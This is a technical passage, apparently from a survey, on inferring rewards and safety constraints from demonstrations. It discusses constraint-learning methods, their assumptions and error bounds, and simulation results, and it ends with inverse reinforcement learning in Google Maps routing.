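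A change in the middle of the log is easier to miss. If half the trips come from each year, the courier takes the bridge in the first half and the ferry in the second. A learner that pools the data estimates that the ferry is late 30% of the time and averages 19 minutes, and that the courier takes it on half of all days. A Boltzmann learner then infers that she is indifferent between the two routes, and therefore that she dislikes the ferry by the equivalent of 1 minute of travel, even though she had a clear reason for her choice on every trip. The real log would probably be messier, because she would need time to notice that the new boat was more reliable.

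Small changes are also hard to detect. An engineer needs about 15,000 observations of a step before a change, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing at the usual 5% significance level that the step's failure rate has risen from 10% to 11%. Detecting a rise to 20% takes about 200 before and 200 after. Viano and colleagues' bound depends on the largest change for any state and action, including those the robot rarely tries. With γ = 0.99, a one-percentage-point rise in a single failure rate puts the limit on the loss at 198 points out of a possible 200. The actual loss may be tiny, but the theorem can't show this. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a policy trained in an idealised environment might fail catastrophically after small changes, even when the designers wrote the reward themselves.

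If engineers can foresee a change, they can collect demonstrations under it in advance. Villin and colleagues mention laboratories that can cheaply alter the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and driving simulators that can alter road conditions. The demonstrators would need time to practise under each change, or their choices would still reflect the conditions they were used to.

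## Inferring constraints from a demonstrator assumed to be optimal

Constraint learning treats reward that the demonstrator could have collected but didn't as evidence of a constraint. It needs the same assumptions about optimality, realizability and dynamics as reward learning, and usually also assumes that the learner knows the reward.

### From an avoided shortcut to a rule

The courier's detour round the lawn earns her 1.25 points fewer per trip than the shortcut across it. An optimal courier would not give up those points without a reason, so a robot that has her reward function infers that the lawn is forbidden.

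This conclusion is sound only if she knew about the shortcut, was able to take it and was trying to save moves. A courier who has never noticed that the grass is firm enough to walk on, or who still avoids the pit that was there last summer, leaves the same record as one who obeys a sign.

Even a real constraint on the demonstrator may not be a rule. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may keep a car below 100 km/h and a weak engine may keep it below 4 m/s². The method treats both limits as constraints, but a car with a better engine needs to respect only the speed limit.

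The inference also depends on having the right reward. If the courier dislikes wet shoes and the robot's reward leaves this out, the robot will mistake her dislike for a rule. A wrong reward can also hide a rule. Suppose the designers tell the robot only that arriving earns 10 points, with no discounting and no penalty for moves. Both routes then score 10, so the robot has no reason to infer a rule about the lawn.

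A learned constraint can therefore forbid safe actions or permit unsafe ones. Forbidding too much can make a robot useless, like the one that stayed at the depot when the only way to the door was across the grass, while permitting too much can cause an accident. A demonstrator's habits and ignorance tend to make the learner forbid too much, and her occasional lapses tend to make it permit too much.

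### Choosing the likeliest constraint

Scobee and Sastry turn this reasoning into a calculation for deterministic environments. They assume that under a set of constraints C, an allowed trip ξ has probability

P(ξ|C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C),

where R(ξ) is the trip's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all allowed trips. Forbidden trips have probability zero. Adding a constraint does not change the numerator for the trips the courier made, so the likeliest constraint is the one that reduces Z(C) the most without ruling out any of those trips. In other words, it removes the most probability from trips that the model expected and the courier never made.

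In the yard, 32 routes reach the door in at most six moves. With β = 1, each six-move route has a probability of 2.9%. If the lawn is forbidden, only eight routes remain, each with a probability of 12.5%, so a record of ten detours is about two million times more likely than without the constraint.

If all ten detours went north of the lawn, forbidding the square to the south as well would double the probability of each to 25%. The method adds one constraint at a time, so the designers need a rule for when to stop. Without one, the learner could keep adding constraints until it had forbidden every route except hers.

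The method never forbids anything the demonstrator did. This prevents some cases of forbidding too much, but it makes the method fragile. If the demonstrator steps onto the grass even once in 10,000 trips, the learner cannot forbid the lawn. Scobee and Sastry leave for future work the rules that people usually, but not always, follow. Their likelihood calculation also does not bound how far the learned constraint can be from the true one.

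In a test with recordings of people, the reward was learned from people walking through an empty space instead of being written by hand. Later recordings were then used to detect a new obstacle. Comparing behaviour before and after a change also helps distinguish old habits from new constraints, because an old habit should show up in both sets of recordings.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Shehryar Malik and colleagues, extended the approach to continuous states and actions. A neural network gives each state-action pair a score φ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be allowed. A trip's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so a trip of 100 steps that each score 0.99 scores about 0.37.

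Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that this can be both too strict and too lax. One doubtful step can rule out a whole trip, but a high reward can outweigh the doubt. The formula weights a trip by its score times exp(reward), so a step with φ = 0.5 halves the weight, while one extra point of reward multiplies it by about 2.7.

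### Dangers that the smallest set leaves out

A learner could explain the courier's trips perfectly by forbidding every square she never visited, but the robot could then only copy her. Constraint learners therefore generally look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Suppose there is an open drain behind the depot, away from the door. No quick route passes it, so forbidding it would not help explain her trips, and the learner leaves it unmarked. If someone later asks the robot to fetch a parcel from a van parked on the far side, the robot may plan a route across the drain.

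Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly which actions such a learner marks. They use the reward advantage A(s,a), which is how much the demonstrator would gain by taking action a once in state s and then going back to her usual policy. A cost function belongs to their feasible cost set if it meets these conditions in every state:

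- Actions she takes have the same expected future cost as her policy.
- Actions she never takes, but which have a positive reward advantage, have a higher expected future cost than her policy.
- Other actions that she never takes do not have a higher expected future cost than her policy.

On the square west of the lawn, stepping onto the grass has a reward advantage of 1.39, so the learner marks it as forbidden. On the square north of the lawn, the courier is three moves from the door whether she crosses the grass or goes round, so stepping onto the grass has a reward advantage of zero. Under a hard constraint, every cost function in the feasible set then assigns that step zero cost, and a robot that starts there may walk across the lawn. The true rule, which forbids stepping onto the lawn from any side, is not in the feasible set because it forbids more than the courier's behaviour requires.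 A learner that could only forbid whole squares would avoid this mistake, but it would still miss the drain.

The effect also appeared in Yue and colleagues' simulations. In two of four grid worlds, the overlap between the learned and true constraints levelled off below 100%, because some forbidden squares did not affect the best route.

Their theory requires either a hard constraint or a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. A courier with a cost budget of 0.1, who can cross the lawn on about one trip in nine, shows why. Crossing saves moves, so her best policy uses the whole budget by mixing the two routes. One of the actions she mixes costs more than the other, and the learner cannot tell from her policy alone how the cost is divided between them. The condition therefore excludes many ordinary soft constraints, because using up a budget exactly often requires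 such mixing.

### An error bound with an unknown denominator

For a hard constraint, Yue and colleagues prove that every cost function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most

(error in the estimated reward advantage) × C_max / m,

where C_max is the largest possible cost and m is the smallest non-zero size of any reward advantage. Suppose costs go up to 1 and the estimated advantages are off by 0.02. If m is 0.1, the error in the cost is at most 0.2. If m is 0.05, the limit doubles to 0.4.

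The number of samples is even more sensitive to m. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their first algorithm needs at most

σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²), with σ = γC_max [ (3 + γ)R_max/m + 1 − γ ] / (1 − γ)²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest reward and ε is the allowed error in total discounted cost. For a yard with 15 squares and 4 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1 and ε = 1, this gives about 74 billion samples if m is 0.1 and 296 billion if m is 0.05. Halving m therefore almost quadruples the bound. A second algorithm, which explores only where a good policy might go, has a bound that is never larger and may be smaller.

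Nobody observes m, because it depends on the true dynamics and the demonstrator's true policy, and the learner has only estimates of both. An estimated advantage of 0.001 might be a real gain or an estimation error for an action whose true advantage is zero. In the yard, designers could set a positive lower bound on m because routes differ by whole moves. On a road network where two routes can differ by a fraction of a second, they would have trouble justifying any such bound.

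The guarantee limits errors in both directions, because every cost function in the true set must be close to one in the estimated set, and vice versa. But both sets contain only the costs needed to explain the behaviour, so a robot using a perfect estimate could still fall into the drain.

### Tests with known constraints

Testing a constraint learner requires knowing the true constraint. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers respect, so they could not use real drivers as the experts. They trained agents that knew the constraints and kept only the runs that obeyed them as demonstrations. Five tasks used simulated robots that had to stay on one side of a line. Two used recorded motorway traffic, where the controlled car had to stay below 40 m/s in one task and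 at least 20 m from other cars in the other.

The table shows the share of test runs in which the learned policy broke the true constraint.

| Task | Adversarial imitation with a penalty | Binary classifier | Maximum entropy | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
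| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The maximum entropy column shows the method from Malik's team. The last column shows the benchmark team's own method, which learns a distribution over constraints. It broke the constraints in 23% of runs on average. These failures happened even though the reward was known and every demonstration obeyed the rule. Adversarial imitation was the safest method on the motorway, but it drove badly. With the speed limit, it collected an average reward of −19.3, compared with −0.9 for the distribution method.

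The team then added random actions to the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of trips broke the constraint. Violations by the learned policies rose markedly. The maximum entropy method performed best, but it also got much worse at 80%.

Simpler methods may work just as well. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that a constrained problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one with reward r − λc, where c is the cost and λ is a suitable penalty weight. A learner that knows r can therefore try to learn the penalty with ordinary IRL. Adriana Hugessen and colleagues took this approach in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and their method matched or outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks. The right λ depends on the environment, though, so a penalty large enough to keep a robot off the lawn in one yard may be too small in another.

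### Asking for a level of confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risk that an inferred constraint permits too much. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method aims to return a constraint that is, with that probability, at least as strict as the true one.

The method represents uncertainty about a trip's safety score φ with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. At 90% confidence, it uses the value that φ exceeds with probability 90%. For a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9, that value is about 0.77. With ten times as much evidence and the same mean, Beta(90, 10), it rises to about 0.86. More demonstrations therefore let the learner relax the constraint without lowering the confidence level.

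The method can also show when there is too little data. The user sets a minimum reward, and if the policy learned under the cautious constraint falls short, the user is meant to collect more demonstrations. In the simulated walker task, reaching a higher reward at 80% confidence took more demonstrations. But the reward can also fall short for other reasons, such as a true constraint so strict that no amount of data would make the minimum reachable.

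At 70% confidence, the policies broke the true constraint in fewer than 30% of training runs on all five robot tasks except the pendulum. At 80% confidence, violations on the walker task eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. Raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward.

These test results are encouraging, but a neural network produces the Beta distribution, and Subramanian and colleagues don't prove that its 90% confidence level is correct nine times in ten. The tests also measure something slightly different from the stated aim. A constraint could be too loose in a place the robot never visits, or only slightly too loose in a place where the robot breaks the rule on every run. The method still assumes that the reward is known and the demonstrator is optimal. If a demonstrator's habit made the inferred constraint stricter than necessary, that would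 not count as a failure, because the aim is only to avoid constraints that are too loose.

### Dropping the assumption of known dynamics

Control engineers have their own way of inferring constraints, based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for a constrained optimum. In the simplest case, with reward r and a constraint c ≤ 0, these are

∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0.

The gradient ∇r points in the direction in which reward rises fastest. If ∇r isn't zero at the point the demonstrator chose, then λ can't be zero either, so she must be at the edge of a constraint that stops her from going further in that direction.

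Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, apply this to straight-line constraints with known linear dynamics and optimal demonstrators. They prove that the learner recovers the constraints exactly if it knows how many there are and when the demonstrator touches each one, and if the demonstrator touches each at enough different points. For a straight wall on a floor plan, two points are enough. If the learner lacks that knowledge, their algorithm provably converges to a stationary point of its objective, which need not be the true constraint.

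*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) drops the assumption of known dynamics. Its method, CF-KKT, estimates the dynamics from the demonstrations and looks for a constraint that roughly satisfies the KKT conditions. It also randomly alters the demonstrator's actions and uses the estimated dynamics to predict the outcome. If an altered sequence would have earned more reward than the original, the method treats it as violating a constraint.

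They prove that such a sequence must break the constraint at some point, provided that the demonstration is globally optimal and that the dynamics and future rewards are exactly right. If the altered sequence were allowed throughout, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best allowed way, and earned more reward, so her demonstration would not have been optimal. This proof needs global optimality, whereas the KKT conditions need only local optimality, meaning that no small change would help.

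The lemma therefore guards against forbidding sequences that are entirely safe. It doesn't identify which step broke the rule or show that the learner will find every danger. Zhang and colleagues don't expect its conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the selected sequences against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks and found that between 92% and 100% contained a violation. However, the training penalises the average over the whole sequence, and in the hopper task a quarter of the states in these sequences were safe.

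When the designers know the form of the constraint but not its threshold, a simpler version of the method can work from a single demonstration. In tests on two simulated robots that had to stay above a position of −3, it estimated the limit at −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed data, estimated −3.99 for the ant. The two errors for the ant are almost the same size, but a limit of −2.05 rules out some safe positions, while −3.99 allows some forbidden ones.

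For this version, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a small error in the learned dynamics shifts the estimated threshold roughly in proportion. The result holds only near the estimated dynamics, and the constant of proportionality has no general limit.

The next table shows how much of a log of mixed safe and unsafe behaviour each version of the full method allows. The last column shows how many steps out of every 1,000 broke the true constraint when a robot was trained with the full method.

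| Task | Truly allowed | KKT conditions only | Altered sequences only | Full method | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, body speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% | 54.3 |
| Walker, body speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% | 74.3 |

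The KKT conditions alone usually permit too much, because they use only places the demonstrator visited. The method forbids everything if it uses only the altered sequences. A half-cheetah trained that way broke no rules but earned a return of −3, compared with 2,338 for the full method.

On balance, the full method forbids too much in all five tasks, yet the robots still break the constraints. Some violations may come from imperfect training of the robots rather than from the constraints. The full method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. CF-KKT learns its constraints without unsafe data, but the robots in this comparison were trained using the mixed log.

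CF-KKT still requires a known reward, including its slope, which appears in the KKT conditions. When the team replaced the known reward with a network trained to match its values, the half-cheetah broke the constraint on 133.5 steps per 1,000. Training the network to match the slopes as well cut this to 51.1. But that training used the slopes of the true reward, so the result doesn't show how designers could use CF-KKT without knowing the reward.

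### Learning from people instead of trained agents

In February 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros published a test of constraint learning on human demonstrations. They recorded people using a keyboard to complete four simulated driving and navigation tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task. None of the demonstrations incurred a safety cost.

In one navigation task, an agent trained without constraints had a safety cost of 49. The method from Malik's team, with the settings that Papadopoulos and Vouros found to work best for it, had a cost of 63, as did the benchmark team's distribution method. Part of the difference comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm that these two methods use, since unconstrained agents trained with it had costs of 57 to 61. Even compared with those agents, the agents trained with learned constraints were no safer. In another task, where the agent had to stay inside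 a boundary, the distribution method cut the cost from about 409 to 5.

The demonstrators may not have been optimal. In the navigation task, they earned a reward of 11.4, compared with 27.5 for the unconstrained agent. Constraint learning treats the whole gap as the effect of constraints, although some of it may be due to people steering slowly with a keyboard.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, trains a network to detect states unlike those in the demonstrations and lowers the estimated value of actions in them, without inferring the constraint itself. It reduced the safety cost relative to an unconstrained agent in all four tasks, by 30% to 93%, but its costs still ranged from 29 to 70. In the two hardest tasks its average reward was below zero, while the people earned 14.1 and 7.5.

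Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that if the learner classifies each state as definitely safe or unsafe, actions outside the demonstrations never have a higher value than the least valuable demonstrated action. SafeQIL instead uses an estimated probability that a state is safe, and they acknowledge that the inequality may then fail. Even when it holds, the inequality only ranks actions and does not limit how often the agent will break the true constraint.

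## Safe sets built from safe demonstrations

A learner doesn't have to assume that the demonstrator is optimal if it assumes only that she behaved safely. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, with a method called CoCoRL. The learner may do whatever the safe demonstrators did, or anything whose effects are an average of theirs. The demonstrators can be slow, clumsy or set in their habits, and the learner doesn't need to know what any of them wanted.

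### Why every policy inside the hull is safe

CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of d known features. A policy π's expected discounted cost is then φⱼ·f(π), where φⱼ is the weight vector of cost j and f(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Both φⱼ and the cost's limit bⱼ are unknown to the learner.

Suppose there are two features, steps on a lawn and steps on a cycle path. Each courier's average discounted totals give a point, with lawn steps on the horizontal axis and path steps on the vertical axis. One courier avoids both and is at (0, 0), a second is at (2, 0) and a third is at (0, 3). The convex hull of these points is the triangle with them as its corners. CoCoRL lets the robot use any policy whose point lies inside this triangle.

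The proof takes one line. A policy π in the hull has f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), where πᵢ is courier i's policy and the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. For every cost j,

φⱼ·f(π) = Σ λᵢ φⱼ·f(πᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ bⱼ = bⱼ,

because each courier stays within the limit.

If the true rule is that the two totals may add up to at most 4, a policy at (1, 1) is inside the triangle and safe. A policy at (2, 3) breaks the rule, although one courier reached the 2 and another reached the 3. A policy at (1.5, 1.5) obeys the rule but lies outside the triangle, so the robot may not use it. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because the sides of the triangle might be the true limits.

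This learner does not infer a rule from the courier's habit of walking round the lawn. The robot stays off the grass only because nobody has shown that walking on it is safe. If steps into the drain are one of the features, the robot also stays out of the open drain behind the depot, which a learner looking for the smallest set of constraints would leave unmarked. But in the fenced yard, the robot still can't cross the grass to deliver the parcel.

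### Why a learned reward can be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues also prove that ordinary IRL can fail in this setting even with a perfect demonstrator. Suppose a courier takes one of two streets each day and may use each on at most half of all days. She can obey both limits only by splitting her days equally. Without constraints, that policy is optimal only if the two streets have equal rewards, so IRL infers equal rewards. But a robot maximizing those rewards could take the same street every day, which would earn just as much reward and break one of the limits.

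This happens because every safe policy may have to randomise when a problem has constraints, whereas an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

A planner with an entropy bonus would happen to split its days equally between the streets here. But a second courier who obeys the same limits and prefers one street by 1 point would still cause a problem. A shared penalty would have to treat the streets equally to explain the first courier, who is indifferent, and cancel the 1-point preference to explain the second. No single penalty can do both, even if the learner knows both couriers' rewards.

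### How many trips the hull needs

In practice, the learner has to estimate each demonstrator's feature expectations from recorded trips. For m constraints and k demonstrators, Lindner and colleagues' theorem gives the number of trips per demonstrator as

d · log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)).

Every policy in the estimated hull should then exceed each limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5 features, 3 constraints, 50 demonstrators, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the sample size is about 20,000 trips per demonstrator.

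That figure is too low. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, but omits a square. When each cost is between 0 and 1 per step, the corrected formula is

log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²),

or about 40,000 trips. A courier making ten trips a day would need 11 years, without changing her habits. The gap widens as the discount factor approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the printed formula gives 200,000 trips and the corrected one 4 million.

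To avoid the ε, the learner can put an error margin around each demonstrator's point and keep only the policies that are in the hull no matter where the true points lie within their margins. With high probability, every policy in this "guaranteed hull" meets the limits exactly. But the guaranteed hull may be empty if the margins are wide, for example because each person made only one trip.

### Reaching the best safe policy

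The safety proof doesn't show that the robot will do its job well. To show that, Lindner and colleagues reintroduce the assumption that each demonstrator is optimal within the constraints. They further assume that rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and that the robot's task comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks.

A weighted sum is highest at a corner of the true safe set, so each optimal demonstrator reveals a corner. If the set has N corners, the robot matches the best safe policy with probability at least 1 − δ after

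k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrators. For δ = 0.05, that is about 1,060 demonstrators for 10 corners and 15,200 for 100. Ten features that each have their own upper and lower limit already give 1,024 corners, and the formula then requires about 200,000 demonstrators.

A second theorem assumes that demonstrators choose whole policies according to a Boltzmann model, rather than being exactly optimal. With β = 1, 5 features, γ = 0.9 and 10 corners, it requires more than 10²² demonstrators. Even this seems optimistic, because someone who picks from a continuous range of policies will almost never pick one exactly at a corner. The hull can approach the corner and the loss can shrink towards zero, but the theorem guarantees a loss of exactly zero.

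The same geometry limits how much CoCoRL can improve on copying a demonstrator. If the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the features and the environment is unchanged, the best point in the hull is one of the demonstrators' points, so the robot could do equally well by imitating whichever demonstrator suits the new task best.

### Results in simulation

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals, 10 restricted squares and four constraints, repeating each test with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated, while the IRL methods caused many violations. An idealised imitator, which chose the best of the demonstrators' exact policies, matched CoCoRL in the original grid and with new goals. In a third test, where 20% of moves were random during the demonstrations and none were afterwards,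 the imitator broke the constraints but CoCoRL did not.

The driving test used a simulated four-way junction, synthetic demonstrations and five random seeds. The constraints allowed the car to collide in up to 5% of steps, leave the road in up to 10%, and speed and drive too close to other cars in up to 20% each. CoCoRL consistently met these limits and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. It did so even when all the demonstrators turned left or right and the car had to go straight, and when the other drivers became more aggressive.

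When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction and received no reward. Stopping is safe in this simulator, but a real car that stops in traffic may cause an accident, so the designers would have to justify this fallback separately.

The successful transfer also depended on the designers' judgement that direction did not matter for safety. The simulator recorded nine features, including the direction of travel, but the team used only the four that described hazards. With all nine, every demonstrator who turned left or right would have had a total of zero for going straight, so the hull would have excluded any policy that went straight, however safe.

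CoCoRL can build its hull without a model of the dynamics, but it needs some way to measure a new policy's feature totals. In the driving test, it tried candidate policies in the simulator, including ones that broke the limits. A robot without a simulator would have to risk running such policies in the real world.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a fourth courier averages 6 steps on the lawn and none on the cycle path, which exceeds the true limit of 4. The hull now includes her point. A policy that gives her a weight of λ exceeds the limit by at most 2λ, but the robot can set λ to 1 if it gains from crossing grass. Having 49 safe couriers in the data would not prevent this. The implementation makes such a point more likely to be included, because it builds the hull by repeatedly adding the demonstration farthest from the points it already has. Lindner and colleagues name the need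 for safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

Realizability fails when a hazard is missing from the features. If the couriers also avoid a sleeping dog but the features count only lawn and path steps, a robot can match their totals exactly and still step on the dog. In a small environment, the designers can avoid this problem by giving every combination of state and action its own feature. The yard would then have 60 features, of which 45 can vary independently, and the hull would need at least 46 couriers with different policies to have width in all 45 independent directions.

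*Safety holds only on average.* The limits apply to a policy's expected total, so a robot whose policy is inside the hull can still far exceed them on a single trip. Discounting weakens the limits further by making late crashes count for less. With γ = 0.9 and a crash counted as 1, a crash 22 moves into a trip adds less than 0.1 to the total. A robot that crashed that late on every trip would still be within the tolerance of ε = 0.1. If every demonstrator's true collision total is zero, every policy in the hull also has a total of zero and never collides. But 40,000 trips without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about one in 13,000 trips.

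The proof still holds when the dynamics change, as long as the costs and limits stay the same, because it concerns feature totals rather than particular actions. On ice, a robot that copied a courier's moves might slide onto the lawn more often than she did. CoCoRL instead has to find a policy whose totals on ice are inside the hull, if one exists. The proof does not cover limits that ought to change with the dynamics. For example, a gap of 20 metres that is safe for drivers with good brakes may not be safe for a car with worn brakes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) is named for the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure, and worn brakes enlarge that set.

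### Regions that every explanation agrees on

Research on robot motion planning offers guarantees about individual states, which would rule out single failures as well as poor average performance. But these guarantees require stronger assumptions about the demonstrator.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the cost function the demonstrator was minimising. Any lower-cost path the demonstrator could have taken must then break a rule. They look for what all the rules that fit the demonstrations have in common, whereas maximum-likelihood inference would pick the most likely rule. In a five-by-five grid, there are about 34 million possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations cut this to 256 if the learner uses only the squares the demonstrator visited, and to 3 if it also uses the lower-cost paths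 the demonstrator avoided.

The demonstrator may be suboptimal by a known factor. If her path can cost up to 10% more than the best one, the learner treats as unsafe only paths that cost less than her cost divided by 1.1. It would still infer from the courier's six-move detour that the four-move route across the lawn breaks a rule. If the allowance is 50%, the threshold drops to four moves, so the route is no longer below it and the learner concludes nothing about the lawn. That is the right outcome if the courier takes the detour out of habit, but if a rule does forbid crossing the lawn, the learner misses it.

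Even with an optimal demonstrator, this method can identify with certainty only the outermost layer of a forbidden region, one step deep. If the demonstrator passed up a path that would have done the task better, at least one state on that path must be forbidden. The method can determine which one only if all the other states on the path are known to be safe, so the path has to enter and leave the region in a single step. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns task descriptions in ordinary language into robot control, still infers constraints from better paths that the demonstrator did not take.

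To learn about the interior, the designers can assume a shape. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the KKT conditions to find every constraint of a known form, such as a box, that fits the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations fit a wall anywhere between 3 and 5 metres from a door. The floor up to 3 metres is then guaranteed safe, anything beyond 5 metres is guaranteed unsafe, and the floor in between could be either.

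The guarantee follows because the true constraint is one of the candidates, so a state that all the candidates mark as safe is safe under the true one. This holds only if the constraint has the assumed form and the demonstrations are locally optimal. Otherwise the learner may discard the true constraint, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is hard to keep with suboptimal demonstrators. In their test with a simulated bartending arm, though, five suboptimal human demonstrations were enough to infer 15 unknown numbers and fully recover the safe and unsafe regions. The method also needs the dynamics in closed form.

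The method can tolerate some kinds of uncertainty about the demonstrator's cost function but not others. In one example, the cost had 20 unknown weights that all penalised longer paths, and the method recovered the constraint exactly. In another, the cost had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have preferred long paths even with no obstacles to avoid. The guaranteed safe and unsafe regions were then both empty.

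Dropping an assumption can only add possible explanations for the demonstrations, so it can only shrink the region that is safe under every explanation. CoCoRL allows any reward and any amount of suboptimality, so it can guarantee safety for little outside the convex hull of the demonstrations. It can identify some policies as certainly unsafe, but only by bringing back the assumption that the demonstrators are optimal.

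Even with the stronger assumptions, the safe region may be too small to use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), the same team calls planning entirely within it "impossible in most realistic scenarios". For example, demonstrations in a cluttered home would have to touch every obstacle. The team instead accepts plans that are safe with a chosen probability and updates the estimate as the robot moves. If a wall is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5 metres from the door, a robot that goes 3.2 metres from the door has a 90% chance of being safe. That figure depends on the designers' prior belief about where walls are, and the demonstrations may provide little evidence to check that belief.

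| Method | Demonstrator | What the learner needs | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Safe on average | Features that capture every cost, and a way to measure a policy's totals | Average cost of any policy in the hull |
| Chou and colleagues, cheaper paths | Safe, and within a known factor of optimal | The dynamics and the demonstrator's cost function | States marked unsafe |
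| Chou and colleagues, KKT conditions | Safe and locally optimal | The dynamics, the form of the constraint and a family of possible cost functions | States marked safe or unsafe |
| Chou and colleagues, uncertain constraints | Safe and approximately locally optimal | The dynamics, the form of the constraint and a prior over its parameters | Probability that a plan is safe, given the prior |

### Asking for informative demonstrations

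The designers can also enlarge the safe region by collecting better data instead of adding assumptions. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) models the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, which estimates the constraint at every point and measures the uncertainty of each estimate. The algorithm finds a place where the boundary is uncertain, then selects two endpoints for a new demonstration so that the shortest safe route between them should touch the boundary there.

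In three simulated tasks with a wheeled robot, the method correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of sampled points as safe or unsafe. When the demonstrations had random start and end points, accuracy was 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92%. For a simulated quadcopter, accuracy was 99.19%, or 94.23% with random start and end points. The evidence for these regions is experimental, and some of the errors were unsafe points classified as safe. At 99.19% accuracy, about 220 of the quadcopter's 27,000 points were misclassified, counting both kinds of error. These errors matter mostly if they lie where a planner would send the quadcopter.

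The method still assumes locally optimal demonstrators who minimise a known measure of path length. It also has to send them near the boundary before it knows where the boundary is. Some experiments allowed a starting point that had only a 30% chance of being safe by the model's estimate. Starting there does no harm in simulation, but a human demonstrator would need to be able to refuse.

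## Systems in use and forecasts checked against events

Route planners, driverless trucks and chatbots use rewards that developers inferred from what people did or said they preferred. Economists have used inferred preferences since the 1970s to forecast how people will respond to something new. These cases differ in how closely they meet the theory's assumptions, how much their designers used the theory, and what evidence the designers relied on.

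### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred travellers' route preferences across the worldwide road network. Each of the roughly 200 million states is a road segment, and each action is a turn. The team trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from different days in the same two weeks.

Few problems suit IRL better than learning how drivers choose routes. A turn nearly always leads where the map shows, so the dynamics are almost known. The model doesn't discount future rewards, which is reasonable when the average drive lasts 13 minutes. The handling of traffic is less certain to be right, because the learner used travel times predicted from past traffic, while drivers may have reacted to the jam in front of them.

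The assumption about the demonstrators is less well supported. The team removed trips with loops and unusually long trips, which also removed some evidence of how people depart from the model. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation mode. Many were presumably following the app's route, so their choices partly reflect the old route planner's suggestions.

The team combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every link in the road network, about 360 million parameters in all, to make it more likely that some reward in the class would fit. The table shows how often the learner's best route exactly matched the driver's route in nine test cities. A hand-tuned planner matched 42.7% of the drivers' routes.

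| Behavioural model | Simple linear reward | Neural network plus an adjustment for each link |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers take the best route, with no noise | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| The team's own method | 45.5% | 50.3% |

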